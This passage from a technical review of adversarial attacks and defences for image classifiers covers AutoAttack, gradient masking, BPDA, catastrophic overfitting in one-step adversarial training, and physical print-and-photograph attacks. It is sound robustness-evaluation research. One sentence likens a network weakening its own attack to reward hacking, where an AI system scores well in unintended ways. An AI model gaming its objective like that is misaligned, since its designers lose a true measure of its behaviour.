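The denominator uses the third-largest logit, so the DLR loss needs at least three classes. If it used the second-largest, the numerator and denominator would be equal for any correctly classified image, and the loss would always be −1, with zero gradient for the attack to follow. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive when the attack succeeds.

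Across the 43 networks, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. The most consistently strong version of ordinary PGD left 54.84% and 50.47%. Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered measured accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, while switching the search from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by only 1 to 2. Carlini and Wagner's loss gave similar averages to DLR, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

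### AutoAttack

No single attack worked on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four with fixed settings and called the set AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes that have the highest scores on the clean image.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses the gradients of the logits to look for the nearest decision boundary, also with nine targets.
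- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. The defences are by Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. The budget is ε = 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031.

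| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
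| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network by only three points. The conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order attack was nearly right for this network but badly wrong for others. For example, Wang and Zhang's defence appeared almost 20 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' but turned out to be 17 points less robust.

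AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks in the study, and the difference exceeded 30 points for eight of them. The original evaluation of the remaining network used 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with far less computation.

AutoAttack can also give a close estimate of a network's true robust accuracy. A different method had proved that one MNIST network resists every attack at ε = 0.3 on at least 93.32% of the test digits. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

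### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from an attacker who follows the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and describes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because the defence contains an operation such as rounding. Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs the image through so many stages of computation that the derivatives become too small or too large to use.

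Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Each is a result that a competent white-box attack should not produce:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attacker could have taken the same step, so the search has probably become stuck at a local maximum.
2. An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
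3. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A useful gradient should lead to errors more reliably than, say, 100,000 random guesses.
5. A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate. Every change permitted under the smaller budget is also permitted under the larger one.

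The last test needs an iterative attack, because FGSM can overshoot even on a network with good gradients. A network that resists FGSM but not PGD shows the reverse of the first sign. This often comes from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of one-step adversarial training.

Xiao and colleagues' network clearly shows the second sign. Its accuracy was 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 32.34% under the best gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case of masking, so a network that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients.

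### Attacking through a step that has no gradient

Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it or rounding its pixel values. If g is the clean-up step and f is the classifier, the model computes f(g(x)). Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so backpropagation through g gives a gradient of zero.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. A clean-up step should leave an ordinary image almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x and the simplest approximation is to treat g as if it did nothing:

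∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, so a pixel with the value 0.43 reaches the classifier as 0.4. True gradients would leave the pixel at 0.43, but BPDA raises it if raising the rounded value would increase the loss. The first few small steps don't change the classifier's input, but once the pixel passes 0.45, the rounded value jumps to 0.5 and the loss changes.

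BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are approximate. It must also use the approximation only in the backward pass. Using it in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different model.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that BPDA defeated, was a direct response to the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with a version of PGD adapted to the encoding and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 without adversarial training and 80% with it. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps on the backward pass and reduced these figures to 0% and 30%.

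The second result is worse than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without any encoding. Adversarial training had made the encoded network resistant to a weak attack. Attacks transferred from another network had already been a warning sign, because they reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), including thermometer encoding. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, including some that randomised the image or the network. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially. Without adversarial training, the six had at most 9% accuracy under attack.

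The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a close match from an image generator before classifying it. The researchers found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's imperfect search for a match disrupted this attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits.

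The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for either, although one claimed only about 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget. The study covers one conference and excludes defences with robustness proofs, so seven out of nine isn't an estimate of how common obfuscated gradients are among defences in general.

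### Attacks with the same number of passes

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks on equal terms. It allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, then stops it and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Many attack programs return only their last image, which may be worse.

The benchmark scores an attack by how small its perturbations are. For each image, it finds the smallest successful perturbation from any attack tested, and these together form an imaginary best attack. It then plots accuracy against ε and measures the area A under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The optimality score is

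(ρε₀ − A_attack) / (ρε₀ − A_best)

where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that always matches the best scores 1.

For example, suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and ε₀ = 0.1, so ρε₀ = 0.09. If the area is 0.03 for the best attack and 0.036 for the one being tested, the score is 0.054/0.06 = 90%. The final score is an average over several models. Because the benchmark only compares attacks with one another, even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that an attack finds the smallest possible perturbation.

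Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest ε that worked. Auto-PGD with several targets scored highest under ℓ∞ on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, BIM scored 94.6% given enough steps, and FGSM scored 62.9%. Under ℓ2, a minimum-norm attack called DDN ranked first on both datasets, although it tied with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10.

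Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. ART runs five random starts by default where the original runs one, and the extra starts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets.

On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss and the other used DLR, which probably explains much of the gap, although the researchers didn't test the effect of the loss separately. They also found bugs that caused crashes, including one in a library's DeepFool attack that occurred whenever an image had a particular class label.

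The benchmark runs each program with its default settings, so a low score may come from a poor default rather than a weak method. Someone who downloads the program and runs it unchanged would get the same weak attack.

### Does a higher loss mean a better attack?

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem described in the previous section, that a failed attack can reach a higher cross-entropy than a successful one. On one adversarially trained network, PGD failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images for which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. The average cross-entropy was higher for PGD's failed attacks than for Carlini and Wagner's successful ones.

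Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), first lowers the probability of the correct class. It then raises the most likely wrong class relative to the correct one while pushing down the class with the second-highest probability, then the third-highest, and so on. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images.

Liu and colleagues report that SDM beats Auto-PGD by about four points on average under ℓ∞, but much of this margin appears to come from the choice of loss. These are the success rates against four defences on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

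| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% |

SDM beats Auto-PGD by 5.06 points on MART, a variant of adversarial training, but beats Carlini and Wagner's older attack by only 0.73 points. AutoAttack is stronger than SDM on three of the four defences tested here, and on three of four with CIFAR-100.

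In the paper's own results, Auto-PGD was slightly stronger than SDM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 and above, which contradicts its further claim that SDM was the strongest individual attack at every budget. The results better support the claim that SDM is efficient. SDM used 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's computation, and its success rate was on average 0.25 points lower. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 points.

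### Does reinforcement learning protect a classifier?

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding the network when it chose the right label, with some choices made at random. Under PGD, a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

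The paper's other tests show that the gradients were masked. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the two networks kept 16.71% and 15.42% accuracy, so the advantage almost disappeared. The second warning sign was present, since attacks transferred from the ordinary network left the reinforcement-learning network with 8.29% accuracy, while white-box PGD in the same experiment left it with 48.84%.

The PGD result is suspicious even without these comparisons, because the ℓ2 budget was 7.0. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 and fooled it on 99.99% of images. A network without adversarial training is very unlikely to withstand an attack with more than twice that budget on half its images.

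Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial examples still exist and that reinforcement learning mainly makes them harder for PGD to find. They measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during the attack, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was about 0.8 on the ordinary network and −0.2 on the one trained with reinforcement learning. Gradients would keep reversing like this if PGD's fixed steps were jumping back and forth over a peak, a fault that Auto-PGD corrects by shortening its steps. They also prove limits on how far an attack can raise the loss, but these apply only to PGD's path, so a different search could still succeed.

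The gain from combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training held up better. The combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training. Under attacks transferred from the ordinary network, it kept 30.88%, compared with 9.53%. The gain therefore isn't limited to fixed-step PGD. However, the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100, so longer training might account for some of it. The adversarial training also used only FGSM, so the comparison network is weak.

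### Can the path of an attack reveal robustness?

Unstable gradients can make a weak network look strong, so an evaluator might hope to learn more by recording every step of an attack. Durgule (2026) tested this idea in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. He compared an ordinary network with two trained against PGD, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and recorded the loss, the similarity of successive gradients and the step at which the predicted label first changed.

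Durgule's experiment doesn't support the conclusion that similar loss curves can hide large differences in robustness, because it compares losses and accuracies measured at different values of ε. The two adversarially trained networks had average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440 under attacks at ε = 0.1, but their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% come from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar loss curves are expected.

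At the first step, gradient similarity averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network, trained at ε = 0.2. Unstable gradients can therefore occur in networks that are truly robust as well as in those that only appear so, so an evaluator can't use them to tell the two apart.

Durgule found that the step at which the label first changed separated the networks most clearly. This measure overlaps with robust accuracy because images whose labels never change count as robust. It also has the same weakness, since a stuck attack changes the label late or not at all.

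## Models that resist one-step attacks only

A network can score well against FGSM and fail almost completely against PGD, usually because it was trained on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this kind of training in the paper that introduced the attack. Their training objective gives equal weight to the original image and its FGSM version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

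On MNIST at ε = 0.25, training with this objective cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Another result was an early sign of gradient masking. The newly trained network misclassified 19.6% of digits when the FGSM examples were computed on the original network, slightly more than when they were computed from its own gradients.

Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step training to ImageNet and also tested the result with iterative attacks. Half of each training batch consisted of images moved one step towards the least likely class. The researchers varied ε at random from image to image, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value. These are the accuracies at a budget of 16 levels:

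| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training brought accuracy under the one-step attack to within four points of clean accuracy, but it gave no useful protection against attacks that take that kind of step repeatedly.

### Label leaking

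When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM instead, the network was more accurate on FGSM images at ε = 8 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label that a network can learn to use.

The linear classifier with four inputs shows how this could happen. Its weights have the signs (+, −, +, −), so FGSM adds the pattern (−, +, −, +) to every positive image and the opposite pattern to every negative one. A more flexible network trained on these perturbed images could learn that (−, +, −, +) means "positive". A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, but the perturbations FGSM computes from it may still be regular enough to recognise.

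In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or when it took several steps. They therefore recommend testing networks with FGSM computed from the network's predicted label rather than the true one. They also found label leaking in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 digits. Nobody had noticed it because the attack caused many more errors than that.

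*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with attacks that don't use the true label, so reading the label from the perturbation can't be the whole explanation. The paper also reports a slightly negative correlation between the gradients at clean and attacked images for some small perturbations, so a step in the FGSM direction may lower the loss instead of raising it.

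Mądry and colleagues found the same problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At large ε, their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the FGSM examples, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples, so training against FGSM was reasonable.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why training on one-step attacks can go wrong. A network can reach an equally low loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much, or by bending the loss surface near each image until FGSM no longer finds the harmful changes.

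For example, take a two-class network and a black pixel, which an attack can only brighten. Let u be the change as a fraction of the budget, from 0 to 1, and suppose the loss is

L(u) = 0.1 + 8u(1 − u)

At u = 0 the slope is 8, so FGSM brightens the pixel by the full amount. At u = 1 the loss is 0.1 again and the network still gives the correct class a probability of 90%, so training on FGSM examples alone would never reveal the peak in the loss at u = 0.5. BIM with steps of 0.25 moves to u = 0.25 and then to the peak, where the loss is 2.1 and the probability of the correct class is only 12%.

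Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of bending in the loss of the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished, but it predicted the loss further from the input less accurately.

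Transferred attacks confirmed that the trained network was weaker than it looked. One-step examples computed from its own gradients gave it an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 36.3% for examples computed on an ordinary Inception v4. Its examples were also less effective against other models, giving Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3. Training had made the attack itself weaker, which Tramèr and colleagues compare to reward hacking, where an AI system achieves a high score in a way its designer didn't intend.

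Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also trains the network on adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks, so it can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. The method improved resistance to transferred attacks, and one of their networks won the first round of the 2017 NIPS defence competition. However, Mądry and colleagues point out that white-box PGD still defeats such networks.

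### Random starts make one-step training work

Tramèr and colleagues also introduced a one-step attack that makes a small random change before computing the gradient, to move away from the area around the original image where the loss curves sharply. In the version that later researchers tested for training, each pixel moves up or down by ε/2 at random, then moves another ε/2 in the direction of the gradient's sign. Every pixel therefore ends up either unchanged or changed by the full ε.

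Training against this attack was unreliable. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained ten models this way on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Their accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting the attack from a uniformly random point within the whole budget and increasing the step to the full ε raised the average to 86.2% and cut the standard deviation to less than one point.

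Their training attack is

δ = clip(η + α sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y))), with each η_i drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 depended heavily on the starting point and the step size. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
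| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

The paper claims that random-start FGSM training is as effective as PGD training. Random-start FGSM did match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but PGD training is 4.6 points better in this table.

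Training with FGSM instead of PGD also saves less time than it first appears to. Wong and colleagues estimate that Mądry and colleagues' original PGD program would take 4,966 minutes on their hardware, about 400 times as long as their own FGSM program. Most of that difference comes from a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also reduced PGD training to 69 minutes. With these changes, training to 45% robust accuracy took 6.3 minutes with FGSM and 17.5 minutes with PGD.

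The time per epoch is roughly proportional to the number of gradients computed. FGSM training needs one gradient for the attack and another for the weights, and took 25 seconds per epoch. Seven-step PGD training needs eight gradients, four times as many, and took 105 seconds.

Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method to prove that, on MNIST, the FGSM-trained network resists every attack at ε = 0.1 on 96.8% of test digits, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Exact verification was too slow at ε = 0.3 and on larger datasets, so the CIFAR-10 figures are only upper bounds on robustness.

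### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0.00% results in the table come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within a few epochs, while its accuracy under FGSM rises.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 convolutional network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, as the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss.

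They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. In deeper networks, they couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

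The simplest protection is early stopping. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack suddenly dropped. This raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training from 0% to 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended early.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts worked by adding variety to the perturbations. Without a random start, FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε (unless it clips the pixel to the valid range), so the network never trains on smaller changes and might become robust only to the largest ones. As evidence, they noted that PGD perturbations against collapsed networks tended to lie further inside the budget.

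Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but setting every pixel of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε, which removed the smaller changes. The networks still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so robustness didn't require perturbations of varied size within the budget.

They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. A pixel that starts at a random point and then moves by α often finishes short of its limit. For a step of α = aε, with a between 0 and 2, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

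ε √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

At ε = 8/255, this gives 6.5 levels for α = 8/255 and 7.1 for α = 10/255, the two settings that worked in Wong and colleagues' experiment. For α = 16/255 it gives the full 8 levels, the same as FGSM without a random start, and training collapsed in both cases. Shorter perturbations are less likely to cause collapse because the error in the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of their length.

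Plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step worked as well as FGSM with a random start, as expected if length is what matters. With early stopping, a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs.

Shortening the step only delays the failure to larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. In one ImageNet run at 6/255, the random start lowered robust accuracy to 0.1%, from 20.6% with plain FGSM training.

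### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, penalises the bending directly. It adds this term to the training loss, multiplied by a constant λ:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

Here η is a random point within the budget. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 0.2) at the starting point and (0, −0.8) at (0.5, 0.5). Their cosine similarity is about −0.20, so the penalty is 1.20.

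The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so shrinking them doesn't reduce it. Minimising it requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights, which makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs without early stopping. The compute figure for GradAlign is its measured slowdown, and the figures for the other methods come from counting gradients.

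| Training method | Cost relative to FGSM training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 3 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 1.5 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5.5 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets and, in further tests, at 32/255. At 8/255, however, two-step PGD was slightly more robust and should take about half the time. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where the robustness of two-step PGD varied greatly from run to run, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

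The result also holds under a stronger attack. AutoAttack left the GradAlign network with 44.54% accuracy at 8/255 and the random-start network with 42.80%.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halves GradAlign's training time and improves on its results. They also report that adding random noise to the training images is enough to prevent the collapse, even without the alignment term.

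### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to "abnormal" training examples, whose loss falls when the attack tries to raise it. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and the paper reports that penalizing them prevents the collapse with little extra computation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, though this may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

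*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. The comparison resembles the label-leaking explanation, with the FGSM perturbation as the pattern. The paper describes fast adversarial training as still susceptible to catastrophic overfitting.

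Many of the remedies adjust the training attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) reviews methods that add random noise and methods that adapt the step size during training. One adaptive method, from 2025, sets the step size for each image according to how closely the starting noise matches the gradient's direction.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead. He saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches while training it with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He also kept a running average of the weights, updated after each batch as

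w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

A network using the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the same period. Pan then changed the weights along a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all along this line, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. The loss therefore provided almost no gradient to push the weights back, as expected from Tramèr and colleagues' account of two equally good solutions.

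The collapse was easy to miss with a weak test. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. The only early warning Pan found was a fall in similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which began 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Checks made once per epoch didn't reliably detect it.

To prevent collapse, Pan tests the network with ten-step PGD after every epoch and replaces its weights with their running average if robust accuracy drops too far. He combines this with a random-start FGSM attack and two penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The networks trained with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs.

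On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method reached 27.15%, which was 0.25 points above the multi-step comparison, with roughly half the computation. Pan took the comparison figures from a published benchmark instead of retraining those networks, so the gap is too small to show that his method is better, but the result suggests that one-step training can now match multi-step training on small images.

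Pan found that the resets don't make plain FGSM training reliable, because the weights drift steadily in one direction and the average eventually drifts with them. His method works only with the added penalties, which need an extra forward pass at each update. It also still relies on a multi-step attack to detect when the one-step training has failed.

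## What printing and photographing do to an attack

In almost all the experiments described so far, the classifier received the exact pixel values that the attacker had computed. When the classifier gets its input from a camera, the attacker can only change the scene in front of the camera. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes how information is lost both in turning the digital image into a physical object and in turning that object back into a digital image.

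### How the pixels change

Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a black-and-white laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots (dithering). In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that small grey images became darker and noisier when printed and scanned. Photographing a print adds further blur and noise, and the result also depends on the lighting and angle.

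*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes on adversarial patches, which are stickers whose colours the attacker can choose freely. Even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, 99.34% of the pixels in a photographed patch differed from the digital version. That figure counts even a difference of one brightness level, so the effect on the attack is more informative. The patches lowered the average confidence of two object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted in digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed, so printing and photographing them removed about three quarters of the effect.

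*TRAP* (2026) also reports that patches optimised only on a computer generally fail in print. Its attack corrects the colours with a small network trained on a colour chart and a photograph of the printed chart.

Camera noise can be much larger than the perturbation without destroying it. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds, and the pixel that changed most between consecutive shots changed by an average of 75 levels out of 255. But random changes mostly cancel in their effect on a classifier, as the comparison between FGSM and random noise showed.

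Resampling can do more damage. The camera's grid of pixels doesn't line up with the original grid, so software has to compute each new pixel from several old ones. Suppose an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels in a row by ε, and the new grid lies a fraction s of a pixel to one side. If the software interpolates linearly between neighbours, a change of +ε becomes

(1 − s)ε + s(−ε) = (1 − 2s)ε

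A half-pixel shift erases this pattern. If every pixel in a block rose by ε instead, the same shift would weaken the change only at the block's edges.

Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, gives an extreme example. He altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% made "tabby cat" the more probable label again. On an image 299 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the outermost pixels by only 0.3 of a pixel, yet it would weaken an alternating pattern there by 60%.

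### The photo experiment

In the 2016 paper that introduced BIM, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether ordinary digital attacks survive printing and photography. They did nothing to make the attacks more durable. The procedure was:

1. Print clean and attacked images in pairs, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet, on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch.
2. Photograph each sheet by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, under normal indoor lighting and from roughly straight ahead.
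3. Use the QR codes to correct the perspective automatically and crop each image to its original size. If the software missed a code, discard the whole photo. This usually removed 3% to 6% of the images.
4. Classify the cropped images with Inception v3, the network used to compute the attacks.

The researchers selected two sets of 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. One was random, and the other included only images that the network classified correctly when clean and mislabeled with at least 80% confidence after the attack. The filtered set represents an attacker who can choose which image to use and check beforehand that the attack works digitally.

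These are the accuracies for the random sets at ε = 16 levels:

| Attack | Clean, digital | Clean, photo | Attacked, digital | Attacked, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| BIM | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Photographing the images exactly reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method went from by far the strongest on the digital images to the weakest on the photos, while FGSM went from weakest to strongest.

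Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate to measure what share of successful attacks a transformation undoes. They take the images that the network classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly under attack, and calculate the share that it classifies correctly again after the transformation. If an attack fools the network on 50 such images and the network classifies 20 of them correctly after they are photographed, the destruction rate is 40%.

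| Attack | Image set | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | Filtered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| BIM | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
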